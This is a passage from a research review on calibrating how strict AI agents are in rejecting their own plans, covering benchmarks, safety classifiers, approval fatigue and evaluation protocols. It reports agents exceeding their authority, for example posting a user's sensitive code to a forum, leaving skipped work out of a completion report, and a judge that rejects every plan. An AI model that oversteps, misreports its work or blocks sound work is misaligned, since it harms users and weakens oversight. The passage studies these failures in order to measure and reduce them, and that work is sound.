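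The agents could check the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They checked before only 7.3% of their actions, and never checked in 58% of the runs in which they acted at all. The best agent, based on GPT-4o, solved 40% of the solvable tasks. The same model solved 78% when it wrote out a complete plan in advance, though the agent could also have written a complete plan and then carried it out.

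Boldness works in a stable world only if the agent knows what state that world is in. These tasks were stable, since nothing changed unless the agent changed it, so Kinny and Georgeff's results would seem to favor boldness. But these agents lost track of the effects of their own actions, or overlooked a rule, and carried on.

Making an agent stricter did not help. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. The share of runs on solvable tasks that ended with an impossible action was 66%, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The share of runs that used up all their steps rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal counted as a step. The reviewer had the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state, so it mostly delayed the agent without providing new evidence.

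The models also rarely gave up. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, but the models, including both the agents and the versions that planned in advance, recognized this in only 9% of runs. On the solvable tasks, they wrongly declared a task impossible once in 1,440 runs. With so few false rejections, they had plenty of room to stop more readily. None of the four models was trained for long reasoning, so newer ones may well track the state better, but that won't help an agent with facts it can only learn by looking them up.

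### Checking after the work is done

A check on the finished result avoids interrupting the agent, but may come too late. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied this with simulated customer-service tasks, in which agents looked up orders, changed them and arranged returns. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and checks its work. After each attempt at a task, the harness had the same model read at most the last eight messages and judge whether the task was really complete.

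| Domain | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Airline (pilot) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In retail, the check cut the share of all runs that ended with an accepted wrong result from 57% to 21%, for less than one cent per run. Roughly 60% of the results it accepted were correct, compared with 40% of all results. That is a large improvement for a check that had only short excerpts of the conversation and no access to the database. In the airline tasks, it caught the same share of wrong results but rejected far more correct ones. The airline figures come from only six tasks, so a few different verdicts would change them considerably.

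The check runs after the agent has finished, and nothing in this setup repairs or reverses the work. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the check may stop the system from reporting success, but the customer still has the money. A false rejection can also do harm. If the check rejects a correct refund and a person sees the rejection and issues the refund again, the customer receives two refunds.

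Checking earlier doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhang, Xu and Chen also tried a version that evaluated the agent's work and attempted repairs. It succeeded on 36% of retail runs, compared with 38% for the plain agent, and cost about twice as much. The two groups of runs weren't perfectly matched, so the small drop may mean nothing, but there is no sign of a gain.

### Judging the whole plan first

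The safest time to reject a plan is before the agent has acted on it. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that checks its plans at this point. The agent answers questions that require finding and linking four facts, such as naming the son of the explorer who sailed along the coast of the continent where a certain person was born. It first writes a plan. Simple programmed checks examine the plan, and then the same model judges it as a whole. If the model keeps rejecting plans, the agent answers without one.

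The judge rejected the plans for all five test questions. It usually objected that the plan didn't guarantee that one step's results would match what the next step needed. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan couldn't remove this objection. A check that rejects everything can't distinguish good plans from bad ones, even if its objections sound reasonable.

Yet the agent did better without the plans. Across the versions with checks, it answered correctly in 12 of the 15 runs without a plan, compared with 1 of the 12 runs in which it carried out a plan. The planned runs also took more steps on average, 15.6 compared with 10.9. Dividing a limited number of steps among four subtasks left too few to recover from a failed search, and a wrong answer to one subtask made the later ones go wrong too. In one run, the agent took the wrong navigator from the second subtask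 into the third and ended up with James Cook instead of John Cabot.

This is a very small experiment. All 47 runs used the same five questions and one model with 8 billion parameters. The 15 runs without a plan covered those questions three times with identical results, so the 12 correct answers are four answers counted three times each. Afoud and Wu also report that the second pass of their main planned version repeated the first exactly. That can't be right, because exact repetition would give an even number of correct answers, and that version had one.

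The larger retail experiment suggests the opposite. Zhang, Xu and Chen gave agents either a plan written in advance for the specific task or an equally long jumble of policy words. The real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 on the simpler ones. It is unclear what the plans' author knew about the tasks, so the plans may have contained hints that an agent wouldn't normally have.

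Three of the four models did worse with their own plans than with the prewritten ones, though the differences could be due to chance. So whether an agent should follow a plan seems to depend a lot on who wrote it and how complex the task is. A judge that rejected every plan would have helped in Afoud and Wu's experiment but done harm in the retail one.

### Replanning after a failure

An agent that has started work knows more than it did when it planned. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested an agent on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a store and saving it as the user's home store. The agent divides a task into subgoals and attempts them in order. If one subgoal keeps failing, the model decides whether it can salvage the plan. If so, it continues from the last subgoal it completed; otherwise, it writes a new plan from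 scratch.

One round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks that succeeded. GPT-5-nano, the main model in the study, clearly improved, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but the new subgoals were also easier to carry out, presumably because the agent had seen how the site worked.

The new plans matched the human plans less closely, even though they worked better on the actual sites. Before replanning, 61% of the steps in the human plans had a direct match in GPT-5-nano's plain-language plans, and afterwards 56% did. In a more formal notation, the share of human steps missing from the model's plans rose from 2% to 15%, though the agent may have already completed some of the missing steps. A judge comparing the new plans with the human ones might have rejected them.

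A failed subgoal is only weak evidence against a plan. Even with plans based on human annotations, the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of tasks and failed at least one in about 62%. Even if a bad plan always failed, a failure would be only 1.6 times as likely under a bad plan as under a good one. An agent that thought its plan had a 50% chance of being bad should raise that to about 62% after a failure, which may not be enough to justify starting again.

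Most of the failures came from how the agent carried out the plan. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open an address directly, the page didn't exist a third of the time. Choosing a different button or link would often make more sense than choosing a different plan. An agent can also change its actions when it should change its plan. The command-line agents in *Failure as a Process* kept replacing their fixes but never their diagnosis. To decide which to change, an agent needs to know why a step failed.

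### What asking a person achieves

In the migration, asking was the best of the five choices because the engineer answered quickly and knew the answer. Real approval requests often go to someone who is barely reading them. According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests for individual commands or file changes. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

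A high approval rate could just mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but the decline within sessions suggests that reviewers become less reliable with each additional request.

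Users give plans much more attention. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Not all of the rejected plans are flawed, since a user may just want something different. Still, one question about the plan before the migration starts would probably get more thought than fifty questions about individual batches, and acting on the answer would take much less work.

Anthropic uses a separate model to block risky actions before Claude carries them out, so that Claude doesn't have to ask for approval constantly. The blocking model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. In earlier measurements on single actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, one user had said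 "clean up the PR," which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the code's history.

A false rejection here usually leads to just one retry, because Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. Self-Step Rejection also limits rejections, but it accepts every step once the limit is reached. That is tolerable for a math solution, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer, but much more dangerous for an agent that could delete a database after enough failed attempts.

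An agent's plan can also be technically sound but unauthorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code there under the user's name, then reports the correct fix. The study judged complete runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3.

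The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so equally often whether or not they completed the task, so checking only for task completion would have missed the problem. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low). An agent can find bugs by reasoning longer, but it can't learn that way whether the user would object to an action.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. Asking may not have caused the improvement, though, because agents may ask more in runs where they are already being careful. The simulated user also always answered and refused every improper request, which real people don't reliably do when they are tired. Agents asked in only 32%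 of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8%, so some models could ask much more often.

Every task behind the 19.2% figure came from a known failure and included something that might tempt the agent to overstep, such as a message from a colleague or an inconvenient obstacle, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. A user who delegates five tasks could expect one overstep, as Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest, only if everyday tasks were equally tempting.

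### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their agents to do

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has included two principles for agents since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An agent should act only within a scope of actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible approaches, keep irreversible actions to a minimum, and tell the user about them. OpenAI lists no change to these principles in the August 2026 update.

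OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making a mistake while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the agent should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. To limit the damage from mistakes, it should control side effects and express uncertainty. But according to *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The migration agent could therefore choose its own batch size, but it should ask before deleting the backup unless the user has clearly agreed to that.

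Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic also suggests that Claude find a way to pose the question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep doing useful work in the meantime. The migration agent could, for example, pause the conversion, message the engineer and compare records with the backup while it waits.

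When a task gets stuck, the constitution allows Claude to report that it can't see a way to do what the user specified. Anthropic considers this much better than getting around a safeguard, and warns Claude against reasoning itself into believing that a rule doesn't apply. Claude may also bring work to an orderly close if it notices that no one seems to know the work is still going on. The close should be orderly because an agent that simply stopped after 600,000 records would lock customers out.

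Both companies leave the threshold to the model's judgment. This is understandable, because the right choice depends on how quickly someone can answer and how much the agent can undo. But an agent with poor judgment can follow the principles as it understands them and still delete the backup.

### Obstacles the user doesn't hear about

A person can reject a plan only if they know something has gone wrong with it. Afoud and Wu therefore designed their system to report, when it declines to answer, which check the work failed and what evidence that check used.

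When an agent leaves an obstacle out of its report, the user may wrongly accept work that the agent had reason to doubt. Suppose the migration agent can't read 12,000 records, skips them, and reports that the migration is complete. Skipping them may have been reasonable, since the other 988,000 customers can now log in. But the engineer doesn't know about the skipped records, so she tells the agent to delete the backup, which she would otherwise have kept.

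## How to measure whether a model is too strict or too lenient

The engineer will hear about the 12,000 skipped records as soon as those customers try to log in. If the agent had rejected a sound plan instead, she would probably never find out, because nobody carries out a rejected plan. False acceptances show up as failures, but false rejections look the same as correct rejections, so a developer who counts only visible mistakes will tend to conclude that the model is too lenient.

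Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that a past decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending from records of pretrial release. A court never learns whether someone it kept in jail would have reoffended. Medicine has the same problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to 1983 work on tests whose results doctors confirm only for some patients.

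De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that standard statistical corrections often fail here, and propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. That won't help with a self-check, because if a model always rejects a certain kind of plan, treating its consistency as evidence of a flaw assumes what the developer wants to test. But the developer can carry out the rejected plans anyway, which courts usually can't do with the options they reject.

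### Carrying out rejected plans

Suppose a model accepts 800 of 1,000 plans, and 720 of those succeed. If the developer knows nothing about the 200 rejected plans, the model's false rejection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. The developer then picks 50 of the rejected plans at random and carries them out, and 20 succeed. This suggests that about 80 of the 200 were sound, so the false rejection rate is about 80/(720 + 80), or 10%. The sample has to be random, because a developer who picked the most promising rejected plans would overestimate the rate.

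To test a rejection, the developer saves the files and the transcript at the moment of the decision. In one copy, the model continues with the rejected plan, and the developer deletes the verdict from the transcript so that the model isn't following a plan it has just rejected. In another copy, the model continues with the replacement plan, because the value of a rejection depends on what the model does instead.

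A single run is weak evidence about any one plan. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) took 148 cases in which two small models had solved a math problem on one to three of four attempts, and increased the number of attempts to eight. In 55 of those cases, the success rate was still between three and five out of eight. Many plans are probably also neither clearly sound nor clearly flawed. Labeling an individual plan therefore takes several runs, although one run per plan is enough to estimate an average over many plans.

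On puzzles, a program can label false rejections exactly. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning into a formal operation. Software then tracked which hypotheses were open and checked whether a rejected one could still have led to a correct solution. The search that followed a typical false rejection took up 37.5% of the trace, but traces containing a false rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer.

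This label doesn't measure recoverability, since a correct solution may exist that the model would never find. The method also needs a finite set of possible solutions, which rules out most agent work. But it does reveal a problem with counting words such as "alternatively" as signs that a model gives up too easily. Li and colleagues found that half of the steps flagged this way abandoned a hypothesis that could no longer lead to a correct solution.

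### What each number leaves out

The table shows four hypothetical checks, each applied to 100 plans, 90 of which are sound. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound plans accepted and the share of flawed plans rejected. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the same two shares, which is low if either share is low.

| Check | Sound accepted | Flawed rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
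|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 90% | 59% | 33% |
| Strict | 20% | 98% | 28% | 59% | 33% |
| Even | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy favors leniency here because most of the plans are sound, so accepting every plan scores higher than the even check. Balanced accuracy corrects for this but can hide how lopsided a check is. In the competition-proof benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56%, slightly better than chance, but its balanced F1 was only 25% because it accepted nearly every step. As with the tool-calling decisions of Gemma and Phi, neither balanced score shows whether a check is too strict or too lenient, since the lenient and strict checks in the table get identical scores. A developer should always report the false rejection and false acceptance rates separately, along with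 the base rate.

Many studies report how often further work changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) measured both by continuing reasoning traces from intermediate checkpoints. For Qwen3, continuing repaired 26.6% of the wrong answers and damaged 1.4% of the right ones. These percentages have different denominators, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how many answers are already right. If 970 of 1,000 are right, the same rates would damage about 14 answers and repair only 8. At these rates, continuing reduces accuracy whenever fewer than about 5% of the current answers are wrong.

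### A check that only recognizes hard problems

The *area under the curve*, or AUROC, is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen sound plan a better score than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so it can't show whether the model uses a sensible one, and a model that ranks its plans perfectly could still accept them all.

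Like a pooled verifier gain, the AUROC can also be high for a check that only tells easy tasks from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with answers to two questions, which works equally well for plans:

| Task | Sound plans | Flawed plans | Score the check gives every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0 |

There are 100 ways to pair a sound plan with a flawed one. In 81 of them, the sound plan is from the easy task and the flawed one is from the hard task, so the check ranks them correctly. In 18, both plans are from the same task, so they tie. The check ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 overall, but it is 0.5 within each task.

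Bulut expresses this as a weighted average, where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between problems).

Here λ is 0.18. It is zero in a benchmark with one attempt per problem, so you can't tell from even a very high score whether the check is judging the attempt or just the problem.

This happens with real checks too. Bulut rebuilt a published type of classifier that uses a model's internal activations four tokens into a solution to predict whether the answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem scored 0.873.

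Checks on finished attempts do better than checks after only four tokens. When *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts at equally difficult questions, models' stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74 on average and 0.78 on agent tasks. Confidence therefore reflects more than difficulty, but a developer has to control for difficulty to measure the rest. A simple way is to pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calls this within-question discrimination. Xiong and colleagues went further and compared candidate steps from the same point in a solution.

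### Controls for a fair test

A model that rejects plans gets more attempts, which may help even if it rejects the wrong plans. To isolate the effect of the model's judgment, the developer should also test random rejection, at the same rate and with the same limits, and attribute only the gain beyond it to judgment. Xiong and colleagues used random rejection in this way with reasoning steps.

Unequal budgets can create a similar illusion. Bulut cut reasoning traces at various points and let the model continue for a fixed number of tokens. Success often jumped at some point, as if the trace had just reached a crucial insight. But a fresh start with a larger budget usually solved the same problems, and the partial trace clearly had value that a fresh start couldn't match in only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model. Long partial traces still helped, since continuing beat starting again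 in all nine comparisons with exactly equal total tokens.

A test of a single rejection should give the old plan and its replacement the same *remaining* token budget, because the tokens already used can't be recovered. But a comparison of a strict system with a lenient one should give both the same *total* token budget.

The developer should also test several thresholds, for instance by asking the AI model for a doubt score and applying different cutoffs. At a single threshold, d′ and c separate discrimination from strictness only if the signal detection model fits the data. If d′ stays about the same as the cutoff changes, the signal detection model fits reasonably well.

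Finally, the test needs to mix sound plans with plans that contain a planted flaw. If every plan were flawed, a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Planting each flaw in a copy of a sound plan also keeps the model from improving its score just by recognizing hard tasks. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because such errors may not resemble the mistakes models really make. Models are also more lenient toward their own errors, so planted flaws probably make a self-check look better than it is. Copying flaws from the model's own failed runs should reduce the problem.

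### Turning error rates into costs

In their study of customer-service agents, Zhang, Xu and Chen calculated what an addition to an agent is worth per run:

value = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC.

V is the value of a correct result, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. ΔP is the increase in the share of correct results, ΔF is the reduction in the share of runs that end with an accepted wrong result, and ΔC is the extra computing cost. V is set at $1, $5 and $20, and L at $2 and $200. The table covers tasks that involve changes such as refunds and cancellations, and its figures are averages over the three values of V.

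| Addition | ΔP | ΔF | Value if L = $2 | Value if L = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten plan | 19.0 points | 16.8 points | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Check on the finished result | 6.6 points | 48.4 points | $1.53 | $97.31 |

On these figures, the plan is worth more than the check when a false acceptance costs less than about $3.40, and the order reverses above that. The check runs after the work is done, so it can't have caused the 6.6-point gain in correct results seen with it, but excluding that gain leaves the order unchanged.

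The formula leaves out the loss from false rejections, a serious omission when judging strictness, because it credits a correct result with its full value even if the check withholds it. The check rejected 83 wrong results and 16 correct ones. If a withheld correct result loses all its value, the check pays for itself only when 83L is greater than 16V, that is, when L is more than about 19% of V. With V at $20 and L at $2, the check would lose about 67 cents per run. Zhang, Xu and Chen acknowledge this omission and recommend following rejected cases through to repair, escalation or abandonment.

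### A protocol for a coding agent

A developer could test a coding agent's judgment of its own plans as follows:

1. Choose 200 tasks with hidden tests. For each one, have the agent write a plan, give it a doubt score from 0 to 100, and accept or reject it before editing any code.
2. Carry out every plan three times, whatever the verdict, each time in a fresh copy of the code. Count a plan as sound if it passes the hidden tests at least twice.
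3. For each rejected plan, have the agent write a replacement and carry it out three times with the same remaining budget.
4. Do the same for an equal number of plans chosen at random.
5. Plant a flaw in copies of 50 sound plans, and have the agent score both versions in separate sessions.

With the figures below, steps 2 to 4 take 984 runs. If that is too many, a developer could carry out only a random sample of the accepted and rejected plans and scale up the counts. The results below are all invented.

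| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Flawed | 24 | 36 | 60 |

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate (28/140) | 20% | 14% to 27% |
| False acceptance rate (24/60) | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| Rejected plans that were flawed (36/64) | 56% | 44% to 68% |
| Accepted plans that were sound (112/136) | 82% | 75% to 88% |

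These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. The interval for false acceptances is the widest of the four because only 60 plans were flawed. Halving its width would take about four times as many tasks. If the agent wrote several plans per task, the developer should compute the intervals by resampling whole tasks, as Zhang, Xu and Chen did, because plans for the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

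The agent's d′, which measures how well it distinguishes flawed plans from sound ones, is 1.1. Its c, which measures its bias toward accepting or rejecting, is −0.3, so it leans toward accepting. In the planted-flaw test, it gives the flawed version the higher doubt score in 36 of 50 pairs, or 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 83%), so its doubt scores respond to more than the difficulty of the task.

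Of the 64 rejected plans, 28 worked when the developer carried them out, compared with 40 of their replacements. The replacements failed on 4 tasks where the original plan worked and worked on 16 where it failed, a net gain of 12 tasks, or 19 percentage points (6 to 32). If rejecting plans at random gains 2 tasks, about 10 of the 12 come from the agent's judgment.

None of this settles whether the agent is too lenient, which depends on the harm from each error. Because the developer carried out every plan, she can apply other cutoffs to the same doubt scores without running anything again. Let R be the loss from a false rejection and A the loss from a false acceptance, as before. The last three columns give the total loss in units of R:

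| Cutoff | Sound rejected | Flawed accepted | Loss if A = R | Loss if A = 2R | Loss if A = 4R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 7 | 42 | 49 | 91 | 175 |
| Current | 28 | 24 | 52 | 76 | 124 |
| Stricter | 56 | 12 | 68 | 80 | 104 |

The same agent is slightly too strict if the two errors are equally harmful, about right if a false acceptance is twice as harmful, and too lenient if it is four times as harmful.

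The replacements help the developer estimate that ratio. Rejecting a sound plan turned a success into a failure in 4 of 28 cases (14%), and rejecting a flawed plan turned a failure into a success in 16 of 36 (44%). If the effort of redrafting is negligible, A is about 3.1 times R, and the stricter cutoff is best. If that effort is worth 5% of the difference in value between success and failure, the ratio falls to about 2.0, and the current cutoff is best.

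However, the 14% is based on only four failures, and its interval runs from 6% to 31%. At 31%, the ratio would be about 1.4 even without counting the resources used for redrafts, and the agent's strictness should stay as it is. Two hundred tasks are enough to show that this agent's rejections help, but showing that it should reject more would require many more rejected sound plans.

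## How to set the threshold

In the coding agent test, the developer could change the agent's strictness by moving the cutoff on its doubt scores. This is the easiest method, but it works only if flawed plans get higher doubt scores than sound ones. If they don't, the developer needs a better check, and can get one by checking each plan several times, training the model or running an outside program. These methods also move the threshold, sometimes without the developer noticing.

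### A cutoff on confidence

Stated confidence was close to useless in Theron's experiment, but a developer can compute a finer score from the model's token probabilities. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. The formula is the same as for the trained step gate, but this method requires no training, only one short extra pass through the model.

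*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this score on complete multiple-choice answers from five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The baseline score, which needs no extra pass, was based on the average probability per token of the model's chosen answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.555 with the baseline and 0.886 with the True/False score. The table shows how different cutoffs would affect 100 of Qwen-7B's answers, using rounded figures calculated from Phalod's error rates.

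| Answers kept | Right answers rejected (of 60) | Wrong answers kept (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 2 | 22 |
| 67 | 7 | 13 |
| 50 | 16 | 6 |

Tightening the threshold to keep 67 answers instead of 80 is worthwhile if a false acceptance does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. Keeping only 50 is worthwhile over keeping 67 only if a false acceptance does more than about 1.3 times as much harm.

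The same score failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. To keep its error rate at 10%, the model would have had to keep only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 54% on ARC-Challenge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494, which is no better than chance. Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.548 with one wording of the question and 0.620 with another.

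A model that believes a misconception will presumably also believe its answer is true. That would explain the difference, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. The DeepSeek result may also be a poor guide to how that model behaves in normal use, because the model was built to reason at length and the test didn't let it. It answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

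A developer should first try scores that need no extra model calls. The total probability of the answer text, without averaging per token, had an AUROC of 0.742 for Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, better than the True/False score. On ARC-Challenge, its AUROC was 0.753, worse than the True/False score. Total probability shrinks as a text gets longer, so it suits short answers but would favor short plans over long ones.

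Phalod tested one answer per question, so the scores may partly reflect which questions were easy. Phalod also found that the True/False score sometimes ranked answers better but was a worse estimate of how likely they were to be right. The developer should therefore choose the cutoff from measured error rates.

### Checking several times

Suppose a check passes 95% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones, and the developer runs it eight times. If the eight results are independent, the error rates depend on how many passes a plan needs:

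| Passes needed | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 8 of 8 | 66% | under 0.01% |
| 7 of 8 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 5 of 8 | over 99.9% | 6% |

Running more checks makes it easier to tell sound plans from flawed ones, and the number of checks a plan must pass sets the threshold. With eight checks, requiring a plan to pass all of them is very strict. Allowing one objection saves 28 of every 100 sound plans from rejection and lets through almost no flawed ones.

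In practice, the checks tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

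When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote did about as well as the best single judge on this dataset and worse on two others. Some of the errors the judges shared may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But the same panel also gave only as much information as two independent votes on a test of which of two responses is better.

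If each check passes 30% of flawed plans, and eight checks are equivalent to two independent ones, a rule that requires every check to pass might accept about 0.3², or 9%, of flawed plans. This estimate is rough because the result depends on which errors the checks share. Suppose one in seven flawed plans contains a mistake that no check can detect, and each check independently passes 18% of the rest. Each check still passes 30% of flawed plans overall, and the correlation between checks on flawed plans is still 0.39. However, about 14% of flawed plans now pass all eight checks, and the same share would pass even if there were eighty.

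Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker judges can raise that number without making the verdicts more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

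Both studies used panels of different models. Having one model check its own plan eight times is probably less useful, since each check draws on the same beliefs. Hossain and colleagues found that two copies of a judge trained from different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Having gpt-oss-20b vote repeatedly on proof steps also added almost nothing.

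Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of examples with trusted labels. They trained a program to pick among four rules and gave it 100 labeled examples from each of eight factuality datasets. The program chose a plain majority vote every time, so majority vote is a sensible default.

A developer can also check the objections instead of just counting them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and verifies them. Its training includes *meta-verification*, a check on whether the problems the verifier reports are real. This greatly reduced the number of invented problems. The developers also ran extra verification to label proofs that were hard to judge, which let them improve the verifier without human graders.

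Checking each objection a second time could help a strict rule. In the eight-check example, about a third of sound plans receive at least one objection. Suppose a second check dismisses 80% of the invented objections and 10% of the real ones. If all these checks are independent, only 8% of sound plans still have an objection, and still fewer than 0.1% of flawed plans have none. The developer can then reject a plan over a single confirmed objection without discarding too much sound work. The gain disappears if the second check confirms the false objections raised by the first.

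### Training the model to judge better

Training takes far more computation up front, but it can improve the checks inside the chain of thought, which have no cutoff to adjust. Three methods from 2026 do this by comparing the model's answers, either complete or partway through a trace, with an answer key, so they affect plans only indirectly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had a model solve math problems and then rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its answers were right. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved an average of 38.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training that rewards correct answers. The model trained to judge its answers used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the score to 40.3%.

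The model also seems to have become better at detecting errors as it worked. When Chen and colleagues gave it partial solutions with planted mistakes, it reached the right answer more often than the original model or the one with ordinary training. The improvement was less clear when it judged another model's complete solutions. It was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the original model and 68.8% for the one with ordinary training.

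The training data could set the wrong threshold. Chen and colleagues made half of the answers in each batch right and half wrong, and rewarded every correct verdict equally, so the best strategy was to reject any answer more likely wrong than right. If the model then works on tasks where only 10% of plans are flawed, evidence that implied a 50% chance of a flaw in training implies only a 10% chance. Keeping the old threshold would mean rejecting plans with as little as a 10% chance of a flaw, which is far too strict unless a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection. Where 80% of plans are flawed, the same threshold would be too lenient, accepting plans with up to an 80% chance of a flaw. A developer could avoid this by matching the mix of right and wrong answers to the intended tasks, or by penalizing false acceptances and false rejections differently.

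*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes DASH, a training method intended to stop models from abandoning correct answers. DASH splits each reasoning trace wherever the model commits to an answer. It rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one, with less reward each time the model confirms the same right answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DASH averaged 59.5% on four math benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for the same training without it. The DASH model also abandoned 41% fewer approaches, judging by phrases such as "let me try another," while its traces stayed about the same length.

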